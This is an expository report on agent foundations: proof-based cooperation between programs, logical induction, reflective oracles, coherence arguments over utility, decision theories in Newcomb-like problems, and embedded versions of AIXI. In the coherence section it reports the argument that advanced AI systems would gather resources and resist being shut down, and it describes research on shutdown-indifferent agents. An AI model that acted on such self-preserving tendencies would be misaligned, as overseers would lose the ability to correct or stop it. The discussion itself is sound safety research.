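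No program is best for this game, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. Barasz and colleagues leave open what happens with three or more players, or in games with several good outcomes that the players must choose between. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent agents will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, mainly because real agents rarely have a perfectly reliable way to exchange source code.

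### What changes when proofs must be short

FairBot searches through proofs of every length, which no computer can finish. Critch limits each robot to proofs of at most k characters. Both robots cooperate if k is large enough and defect if k is too small for any useful proof.

This works because the proof of cooperation grows much more slowly than the limit k. The argument is the same for every k, so the proof for a particular k is a fixed general argument followed by the number k. A limit of 10^100 characters takes only 333 binary digits to write.

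To state the theorem exactly, write □[m]φ for "φ has a proof of at most m characters". Let E(m) bound the number of characters PA needs to confirm that a proof of m characters exists. Let f(k) be a computable limit that grows faster than E(c × log k) for every constant c. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem is then:

if ⊢ □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a threshold K such that ⊢ p(k) for all k > K.

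For two FairBots, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate when their limit is k. Critch expects E(m) to be roughly proportional to m in well-designed proof software, so the condition on f is easy to meet. The theorem also extends to pairs of different programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will and searches further when its opponent's code is longer. However, the paper proves only that a threshold exists and doesn't give its value, so an engineer couldn't use the result to work out how long the search must be.

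A revised version appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, according to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Game theorists and AI researchers still use the construction. For example, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation in an appendix, but for the original version, which has no limit on proof length.

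### Prices for statements nobody has proved

A robot that acts only on what it can prove will often lack the proofs it needs. Suppose it wants to know whether a slow planning program will output an even number, but has no time to run it. The program is fully specified, so measuring its surroundings won't help, and the robot needs to assign a probability to a mathematical fact.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Every theorem follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so the robot would have to be as sure of every theorem as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out the problem in 1950.

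*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Prices change from day to day, while a slow deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems.

A trader is a rule that turns the day's number n and the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. An efficient trader computes its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On day n, the trader's holdings have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved by that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that no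 efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof arrives on day 20. A trader that buys one share a day never risks more than $10. After day 20 it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling.

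Self-reference could prevent the market from settling on a price. Take a sentence that means "my price is below 50 cents". Traders should buy it when its price is below 50 cents, since it is then true, and sell it otherwise, since it is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with prices. For example, a trader that buys one share at 49 cents and sells one at 51 must do nothing at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

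### Building the market

The construction relies on the fact that, for any single trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders and combines more of them each day into one "supertrader", giving each a budget so that none can make unlimited gains from the others' losses. It then sets prices at which the supertrader has practically nothing to gain, so no efficient trader can exploit them.

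Proofs that logical inductors have a given property usually describe a trader that would profit if the property failed. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but may be very slow to prove. If its price on day n kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 10 cents. So the price on day n must approach $1 as n grows, even if the proof would arrive centuries later.

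Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other properties. In the limit, the prices form a consistent set of probabilities. If no efficient method can predict the later digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If exactly three of every seven related sentences are true, and nobody can tell which three, the seven prices eventually add up to about $3.

Logical inductors also come to trust their later prices more than their current ones, which is a weaker form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proof systems. The consistency of PA shows how this trust can coexist with Löb's theorem. If PA is consistent, then for every n it proves that no contradiction has a proof shorter than n characters, because there are only finitely many cases to check. A logical inductor over PA therefore becomes confident in these sentences, and their prices approach $1. PA cannot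 prove the full statement that it is consistent, and the price of that statement settles strictly below $1, so the inductor does not become certain of it.

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen desiderata for reasoning about unproved mathematics, many of them from earlier work by philosophers and logicians. They designed the algorithm to meet two of these, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten others followed without being designed in, which is good evidence that the definition captures something real.

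### Why nobody runs it

The guarantees concern the long run, and the known bounds on how quickly they take effect are poor. If every price on day 23 were replaced with zero, the sequence would still satisfy the definition, so an engineer who needs an answer that day gets no guarantee. The algorithm also wastes computing time and has no way to prioritize the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

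One of the seventeen desiderata is that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a general law should become certain of it, but no computable method can do this and also be consistent in the limit. It is also still unclear whether logical inductors give sensible answers about impossible situations, such as the robot opening a vent it can prove it will leave shut.

The definition of consistent probabilities for sentences comes from the logician Haim Gaifman, and the idea of testing beliefs with bets goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. The full paper is a preprint of more than 120 pages. A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), appeared at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge, so specialists accepted the result as a contribution to their field. However, it refers readers to the preprint for the proofs.

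### Players who must predict each other

Logical inductors predict mathematics, which their predictions do not affect. But a robot that shares a heating main with another robot has to predict a robot that is also predicting it, so each prediction depends on the other. Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming the players are in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. That assumption does not explain how players who start out ignorant of each other would reach an equilibrium.

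In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who repeat a game forever, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best reply will eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. The result assumes that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

This condition is hard to meet because the prior covers some class of strategies, and the best reply to that prior must belong to the same class, or the other players will have ruled it out. The class of all strategies a computer program can carry out fails in a game where each player shows heads or tails and the first player wins if they match. If a program could learn to predict every computable opponent, one opponent could run that program and always do the opposite of its prediction. So the class must include players who can do more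 than ordinary programs, and those players must then predict each other. John Nachbar, and later Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that no class can meet several natural sets of conditions.

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Given a program T, an input x, an output and a number p, it answers as follows:

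- yes, if T produces that output on x with probability greater than p
- no, if the probability is less than p
- yes or no at random, with any odds, if the probability is exactly p

The random answers prevent paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output heads with probability above 1/2, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2, so a random answer is correct. Some programs run forever without producing an output, and the oracle assigns their missing probability to the possible outputs.

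A player with a reflective oracle can find its best reply by asking one question. Suppose it expects a payoff of 0.7 from heads and 0.5 from tails, on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks the oracle whether a program that outputs heads with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.6 does so with probability above 1/2. The oracle answers yes, so the player shows heads. If the two payoffs are equal, the oracle's random answer determines the choice. The best reply is therefore also a program that uses the oracle, so the class of such programs contains its own best replies.

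### The 2025 result

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Two of its four authors, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, had announced a solution with Fallenstein at a 2016 conference. The new paper acknowledges that the 2016 version neither stated nor proved the solution fully correctly, and it supplies the missing class of strategies and the proof.

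Ordinary Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly now converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. A further theorem covers players who do not know the game, or even that other players exist. These players use Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act for a while as if it were true, then pick again. For any computable game and any margin ε, the probability that a player is within ε of its best reply approaches 1.

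The strategies are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell when it has settled. This property is much weaker than computability, which requires a program that stops with the right answer, but much stronger than mere existence.

Wyeth and colleagues also explain why the earlier impossibility theorems do not apply. Nachbar's theorem assumes that every random strategy in the class has a deterministic one in the class that closely follows it, which is false here. Foster and Young's assumes tiny random adjustments to the payoffs, so that two actions are never exactly equal in value and players never randomise. The new class does not allow arbitrary adjustments of this kind, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. This way of avoiding the theorems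 is mathematically sound, but it depends on the exact ties that the oracle produces.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call reflective oracles a "landmark" and use them in a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Two identical copies can then cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma without reading each other's code, whereas FairBot has to read its opponent's. Most of the paper's thirteen authors work at Google, which suggests interest well beyond the small groups that began this work, but Hutter is an author of both 2025 papers, so the praise is not fully independent.

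The least realistic assumption is that all the players use the same reflective oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and players with different ones may complete the same unfinished calculation differently. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for players in general, but more reasonable for a single agent predicting itself. They also speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

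## Using decision theory: what rational choice requires

The players in the last section and the caretaker robot all choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Researchers took this rule from economics and philosophy, along with an argument that any sufficiently capable agent will come to act as if it followed the rule. If the argument is right, people can predict something about AI systems that nobody has designed yet.

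### From preferences to numbers

Decision theorists start with preferences and derive utilities from them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry puts it, roughly, an agent prefers A to B if it takes A to be more desirable or choice-worthy. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that orderly enough preferences work exactly like comparisons between numbers. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability, and it has four axioms:

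- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

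An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when

Σ P(o given X) × u(o) ≥ Σ P(o given Y) × u(o),

where o runs over the possible outcomes. This is a representation theorem, a proof that anything satisfying certain axioms behaves as if it had a certain structure.

We can work out the caretaker robot's utilities from its preferences. It gave 10 to a day with every room at 20 degrees and −100 to a day with a burst pipe. These two numbers are arbitrary, except that the better day must get the higher one. To find the robot's utility for a day with one cold room, we offer it a choice between that day for certain and a gamble between the other two. Suppose it is indifferent when the gamble has a 95% chance of the better day. Then the day with one cold room has a utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 ×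 (−100) = 4.5. We can place every other outcome on the scale in the same way, and the independence axiom ensures that average utility then ranks all lotteries in the robot's order of preference.

The theorem doesn't imply that the robot calculates anything. It also gives no reason why the robot should satisfy the axioms.

### The argument from money pumps

The usual reason for obeying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them will lose out. Suppose the robot prefers plan A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and £1, then B for C and £1, then A for B and £1. The robot accepts each time and ends up with the plan it started with, £3 poorer.

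Philosophers call this a money pump. The robot has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. It could have kept its money by refusing all three trades.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, used this idea in 2007 to argue that self-improving AI systems would maximise expected utility, and Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) is a well-known later version. Researchers call it the coherence argument. It usually goes as follows:

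1. An agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to describe them as maximising expected utility.
4. Such systems will pursue goals, and will therefore tend to gather resources and resist being shut down.

The claim that advanced systems avoid dominated strategies needs qualification, because consistency takes computing time. A robot might sensibly tolerate a flaw if finding it would take more resources than anyone could gain by exploiting it. Yudkowsky allows for this by judging coherence from the human point of view. A machine might still act on circular preferences where avoiding them is too hard to compute, but people could not detect them either, so they might as well treat its preferences as coherent. Most of the dispute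 concerns the other steps in the argument.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley examined the theorems that people cite for it and found that none of them states it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem from statistics concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Several readers objected that these are still theorems about coherence. That is a fair objection to the title, but it doesn't support the premise.

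Thornley's main target is completeness. Someone choosing between two envelopes with £10 in each is indifferent, and adding a penny to either one makes them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be unable to rank them, even if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and no utility function can describe it. If "no preference" meant equal utility, the egg and the egg with a dollar would both have the same utility as the album, but the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

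The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a way to exploit such an agent. Suppose it owns the egg and the dollar. A dealer offers to swap them for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. The agent has no preference at either step, so it may accept both offers and lose a dollar, even if it knew about both in advance.

Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and dollar for the album then keeps the album. This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent can keep A or give it up for a choice between B and C. The policy would conflict with its preferences only if it ruled out B, for being worse than A, when the agent prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than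 A, and the agent would have kept A because it knew both later options were worse.

Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher whose 2022 book defends all four axioms with money pumps, would reject the policy because he holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead. On that view, having once owned the dollar is no reason to refuse the egg alone. Thornley replies that this is a claim about what rationality requires, while the coherence argument depends on a prediction about what advanced AI systems will do, and a system that benefits from remembering its past choices may well remember them. Completeness also matters for the rest of the theorem, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume it.

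One reader found a flaw in the policy. Suppose the robot turns down £50 for a better gamble, the gamble pays only £10, and someone then offers the robot £40 in exchange for the £10. The policy forbids the robot from accepting, since £40 is less than the £50 it turned down. Thornley accepted the point and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new in the meantime.

Another reader argued that an agent following the policy will eventually act as if its preferences were complete, because each choice restricts the later ones. Thornley agrees that this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but thinks it might take a very long time. For example, after choosing the egg over the album, the agent must refuse a slightly damaged album, but it can still lack a preference between the egg and a slightly better album.

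This matters in practice because Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to make agents safer. An agent with no preference between being shut down early or late would have no reason to interfere with its off switch. Researchers have begun training agents with such gaps.

### A market that nobody can exploit

John Wentworth came to incomplete preferences through finance. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth describes wondering what utility function a financial market has. Wentworth concluded that it has none, even though the coherence argument implies that an efficient market should have one because extracting money from it is extremely hard.

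Suppose a market consists of two traders who together hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. Alice always keeps two-thirds of her wealth in Apple and one-third in Google, and Bob does the reverse. If Alice has 80% of the wealth, supply equals demand when a Google share costs two-thirds of an Apple share. If Bob has 80%, it costs one and a half Apple shares. An outsider who offers one Apple share for one Google share will find a taker in the first case but not in the second. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so no utility function over those totals can produce both responses. Still, nobody can drain the market through a cycle of trades, because Alice and Bob each refuse any trade that leaves them worse off.

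Which of the two cases holds depends on how the market reached 150 shares of each, because some sequences of trades enrich Alice and others enrich Bob. W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that a group's demand is independent of how its wealth is distributed only if all its members would spend an extra pound in the same way.

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) generalised the example. A committee that acts only when every member agrees will often keep whichever of two options it already has. Any consistent set of preferences over finitely many options, even one that leaves some pairs unranked, describes the behaviour of some such committee in which each member has a utility function. Wentworth suggested that the human mind might be such a committee.

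Nate Soares disagreed in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), which reconstructs a conversation between the two about a market in peppers and mushrooms. (Its worked example mistakenly swaps the two traders' holdings. Once corrected, it still supports Wentworth's point if the outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.) Soares first says that the market can have preferences about who owns what, instead of about totals. Wentworth replies with two offers that such a market would turn down. Alice would veto the first, in which she loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. Bob would veto the second, in which Alice gains 3 peppers and he loses 2 mushrooms. Together, the offers would give Alice 2 more peppers and leave Bob's holdings unchanged. Soares answers that clever traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper.

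This changed Wentworth's mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and Lorell (2023) argue that a committee with gaps in its preferences has a reason to close them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree.

| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with a certain probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with mushroom 10 percentage points less often and pepperoni 10 points more often. David's expected utility rises by 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1, and John's by 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1. Both therefore want the contract, and a committee that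 keeps signing such contracts will end up with a single utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch. It assumes that the members have the same beliefs about future offers, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Thornley objects to the second assumption. An agent that looks ahead will accept anchovy because it knows pepperoni is coming, so it can avoid the loss and keep its gaps. A short-sighted agent won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change. Thornley concedes that a designer who looks ahead, or a training process that rewards good results, could close the gaps in a short-sighted agent. Whether training does this is an empirical question.

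### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah objects to the last step of the coherence argument, from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, restates the objection with two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So the fact that a system maximises some utility function does not show that it has goals.

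The first of these premises is easy to prove. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of the world in which the robot does everything it actually does, and 0 to every other history. The robot then maximises its utility, even if it spends the day paying to go round in circles. Katja Grace (2021) restates the objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, using a creature that only twitches.

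Shah also considers the theorem in a world without chance. The axioms about lotteries then don't apply, and the remaining axioms require only that the agent rank outcomes consistently. It would be strange if this alone implied that an AI system will try to take over the world, since that depends on which outcomes the system ranks highly, and the axioms don't specify those.

Grace disagrees with Shah and thinks coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards goals. An agent that already cares about outcomes, but in an inconsistent way, does badly by its own standards and so has a reason to become more consistent. Other defenders argue that developers grade AI systems on results, so a system that wastes effort going in circles gets a lower grade. Its behaviour could count as coherent if it preferred going in circles, but training would remove that preference.

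The reply about training is convincing within its limits, and Shah also expects developers to build goal-directed systems. But the reply depends mainly on facts about how people train AI, and only slightly on the theorem.

Vanessa Kosoy thinks both critics attack a weak version of the case. Kosoy starts with goal-directed systems, because people want AI to achieve goals and fear AI with bad ones, and asks which mathematics describes such systems best. In Kosoy's view, the representation theorems are moderate evidence for expected utility because their axioms are natural. The theories built on expected utility, including control theory, game theory and learning theory, are stronger evidence. Kosoy says a critic who wants to overturn expected utility should show where those theories fail and offer something better. For instance, Kosoy asks Thornley whether there is a version of AIXI with incomplete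 preferences, and whether an agent with such preferences would pass them on to an agent it builds.

Neither objection refutes Kosoy's position, but it supports only the more modest claim that expected utility may be the best tool for studying agents that pursue goals. The coherence argument was supposed to show that advanced AI systems will be agents of this kind, and none of the theorems shows that.

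### When someone has predicted the choice

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply once each option has a probability for each outcome. Decision theorists disagree about what those probabilities are when other people can predict an agent's choice. Their standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. The open one contains $1,000, and the closed one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

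| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. If it takes one box, the closed box is probably full, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

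Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice would cause. The closed box is already full or empty, and the agent's choice cannot change that. If q is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

Causal decision theorists accept that people who take one box end up richer on average, but they deny that this is the right test, because it compares people in different situations. Most people who take one box had a million dollars in front of them, while most who take both did not. Likewise, people who go to hospital are more likely to die within a month than people who stay at home, but that is no reason for a sick person to stay at home. A fair test would compare two people facing boxes with the same contents, and the one who takes both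 would always get $1,000 more. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1981 that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, so their wealth is no evidence that they chose well.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third answer, functional decision theory, in a 2017 paper. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be running in more than one place. Two calculators of the same model give the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. If the predictor worked by running a copy of the agent's reasoning, its prediction must match the agent's choice for the same reason. The agent therefore chooses the output that would have the best results everywhere the function runs, which means taking one box.

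This differs from treating a choice as evidence. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Soares (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), gives an example. A homeowner hears a rumour that the house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and reliable predictor, who knows whether it does, then sends a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if the house is free of termites and the homeowner will pay, or if the house has termites and the homeowner will refuse.

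A homeowner who follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying means there are no termites. But paying doesn't get rid of any termites. If 1% of houses have them, homeowners who would refuse lose $10,000 on average, while those who would pay lose $10,990, because they also hand over $1,000 whenever their house is sound. A homeowner who follows causal or functional decision theory refuses.

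### How philosophers received functional decision theory

The *Journal of Philosophy* is among the most selective in the discipline, so its editors evidently took the theory seriously. But Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, reviewed the original 2017 paper for a journal that rejected it, and published his objections on a blog in 2018. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear and poorly situated in the existing literature, and did not support its main claims with coherent arguments.

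Schwarz also thought functional decision theory was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend it because they think agents who follow it do better, but Schwarz describes cases where they do worse. In one, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory tells him to have the child, though he already exists and would be happier without one. Defenders can reply that Schwarz counts only men who were born, and that men whose fathers did not follow the theory were less likely to be born.

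Schwarz's other main complaint is that the agent must work out what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output from the one it has, which is like asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of how to do this. The caretaker robot has the same difficulty when it tries to imagine opening a vent it can prove it will leave shut.

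In 2019, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill published a critique on LessWrong with an example that has become standard. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box is free but may contain a bomb. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in the left-hand box only if it expected the agent to take the right-hand one. The predictor has left a note saying that it expected the agent to take the right-hand box and that the bomb is in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice sets no example for anyone.

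Under functional decision theory, the agent takes the left-hand box and burns to death. MacAskill considers this plainly wrong, because an agent who knows exactly what each option leads to should choose the better one. Defenders replied that the agent should be judged by its policy over all the situations the predictor might have created. An agent disposed to take the left-hand box saves $100 almost every time and dies in one of every 10²⁴ cases, so by that standard paying the $100 is the better policy only if the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶.

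| | Newcomb's problem | Termite letter | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | takes both boxes | refuses | pays $100 |
| Evidential | takes one box | pays | pays $100 |
| Functional | takes one box | refuses | takes the bomb |

MacAskill also doubts that functional decision theory reliably gives the answer its inventors want in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on a crude correlation, such as the agent's nationality, and doesn't model the agent's reasoning, the theory recommends taking both boxes, even though people who take one still do better on average. It may also be unclear whether a predictor is running the agent's function or a different one that tends to give the same output. This last objection doesn't depend on intuitions, and it matters for AI because two trained networks may reason alike without being copies.

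### What a thought experiment can settle

Decision theorists test a theory by comparing what it recommends in these cases with what seems right. The comparison provides useful evidence when people agree about the case before they choose a theory. Someone who finds it absurd to pay for good news about termites has a reason to reject evidential decision theory, and the example doesn't depend on any disputed assumption about bombs or ancestors.

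Newcomb's problem fails this test. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. The two camps agree about the payoffs and the arithmetic but disagree about what to hold fixed when comparing agents. Causal decision theorists hold the contents of the boxes fixed, while supporters of functional decision theory hold the predictor's method fixed and let the contents vary. Each side's favourite test therefore assumes that side's conclusion, and the bomb case raises the same disagreement with higher stakes. Both sides meet this report's criterion of correctness, and their dispute is about conceptual fit.

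The disagreement narrows when the question is what kind of agent to build. A causal decision theorist who programs a robot before the predictor examines it will program it to take one box, because the program then causes the predictor to fill the box. A robot that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite itself will rewrite itself to take one box for the same reason, but only for predictions that are still to come. If it rewrites itself on Monday and then meets a predictor who scanned it on Sunday, it will still take both boxes and probably find the closed one empty.

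## Using learning theory: guarantees for an agent smaller than its world

An agent that maximises expected utility needs probabilities, and the examples in the last section supplied them. Learning theory studies how an agent can learn from experience to predict and choose well. Most of its theorems assume that the agent considered the true environment as a possibility from the start. An embedded agent can't do this, because the world is too big and contains the agent itself. Some agent foundations researchers therefore look for guarantees that need a weaker assumption.

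### An agent that considers every program

Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, is the field's standard idealised model of a learning agent. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans for the greatest expected reward. At step t, AIXI takes the action aₜ that achieves the first maximum in this expression:

max[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ[ν] 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₘ given a₁…aₘ)

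- aₜ is the action at step t, and eₜ is what AIXI then perceives, including a reward rₜ. The last step is m.
- ν is one environment, and ν(e₁…eₘ given a₁…aₘ) is the probability of those perceptions in it if AIXI takes those actions.
- K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν, so 2^(−K(ν)) is the prior weight of ν.
- The alternating sums and maxima average over what AIXI might perceive next and assume that it will choose the best action at every later step.

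The formula needs no separate learning rule, because environments that gave a low probability to what AIXI has already perceived contribute little to the sum.

Suppose the caretaker robot worked this way with only two programs. In the first, which is 10 bits long, opening the vent always cools the lobby. In the second, which is 13 bits long, the vent fails on Sundays. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so before its first Sunday the robot gives the first program a probability of 8/9. Cooling the lobby with the vent earns 1 point. A fan never fails, but it is noisy, so using it earns 0.9. With only one Sunday ahead, the fan is slightly better, because the vent's expected reward is 8/9, or about 0.89. With two ahead, the robot can try the vent first and switch to the fan if the vent fails. This has an expected reward of 8/9 × 2 + 1/9 × 0.9, or about 1.88, while using the fan twice earns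 1.8. The robot therefore tries the vent, because it can use what it learns on the first Sunday to choose better on the second.

AIXI can't treat itself as part of the environment in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself. It therefore never considers an environment that contains AIXI. Limiting the computing time doesn't help, because a robot that tries every program that finishes within an hour needs far more than an hour to do so, and its own program is not among those it tries.

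### Adding the agent's own actions to the predictions

Researchers often say that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, but usually without proof. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the most direct repair, called joint AIXI. This agent predicts both its actions and its perceptions, treating them as one sequence generated by an unknown program. It evaluates an action by predicting what usually follows that action in such sequences. The action therefore counts as evidence about which program is running, much as in evidential decision theory.

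Suppose a lamp lights when, and only when, the robot presses a switch. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily. If the rule that the lamp copies the switch has prior weight w, AIXI's probability for the lamp's true history never falls below w, however long the history. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of presses, joint AIXI's probability for the lamp's history shrinks to zero. A hypothesis in joint AIXI gains weight by predicting both the presses and the lamp, so one that predicts the presses well can outweigh the copying rule even if it is sometimes wrong about the lamp.

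Joint AIXI avoids this failure if it rescales its probabilities for the next symbol to add up to 1. They can otherwise add up to less, because some programs stop producing output. It then eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions it takes. Both results adapt theorems that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 about sequences in which only some of the digits follow a rule. Nobody knows whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance.

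The negative result covers only switch presses that an adversary has picked. Joint AIXI might never press the switch in such a pattern, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would learn to behave well. They prefer a version of AIXI that has a reflective oracle and can include itself among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles to build a joint predictor that avoids these failures. But an agent with a reflective oracle still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the model implies about an agent that improves itself.

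### When the truth is not on the list

Learning theorists call an environment realizable if it is among the agent's hypotheses. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that in a realizable environment, a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, at least for the course of action it actually follows. The limit described in the first section also bounds the agent's prediction error relative to those true probabilities. If the environment is not realizable, the limit bounds the error only relative to the agent's own hypotheses, and even the best of them may predict badly.

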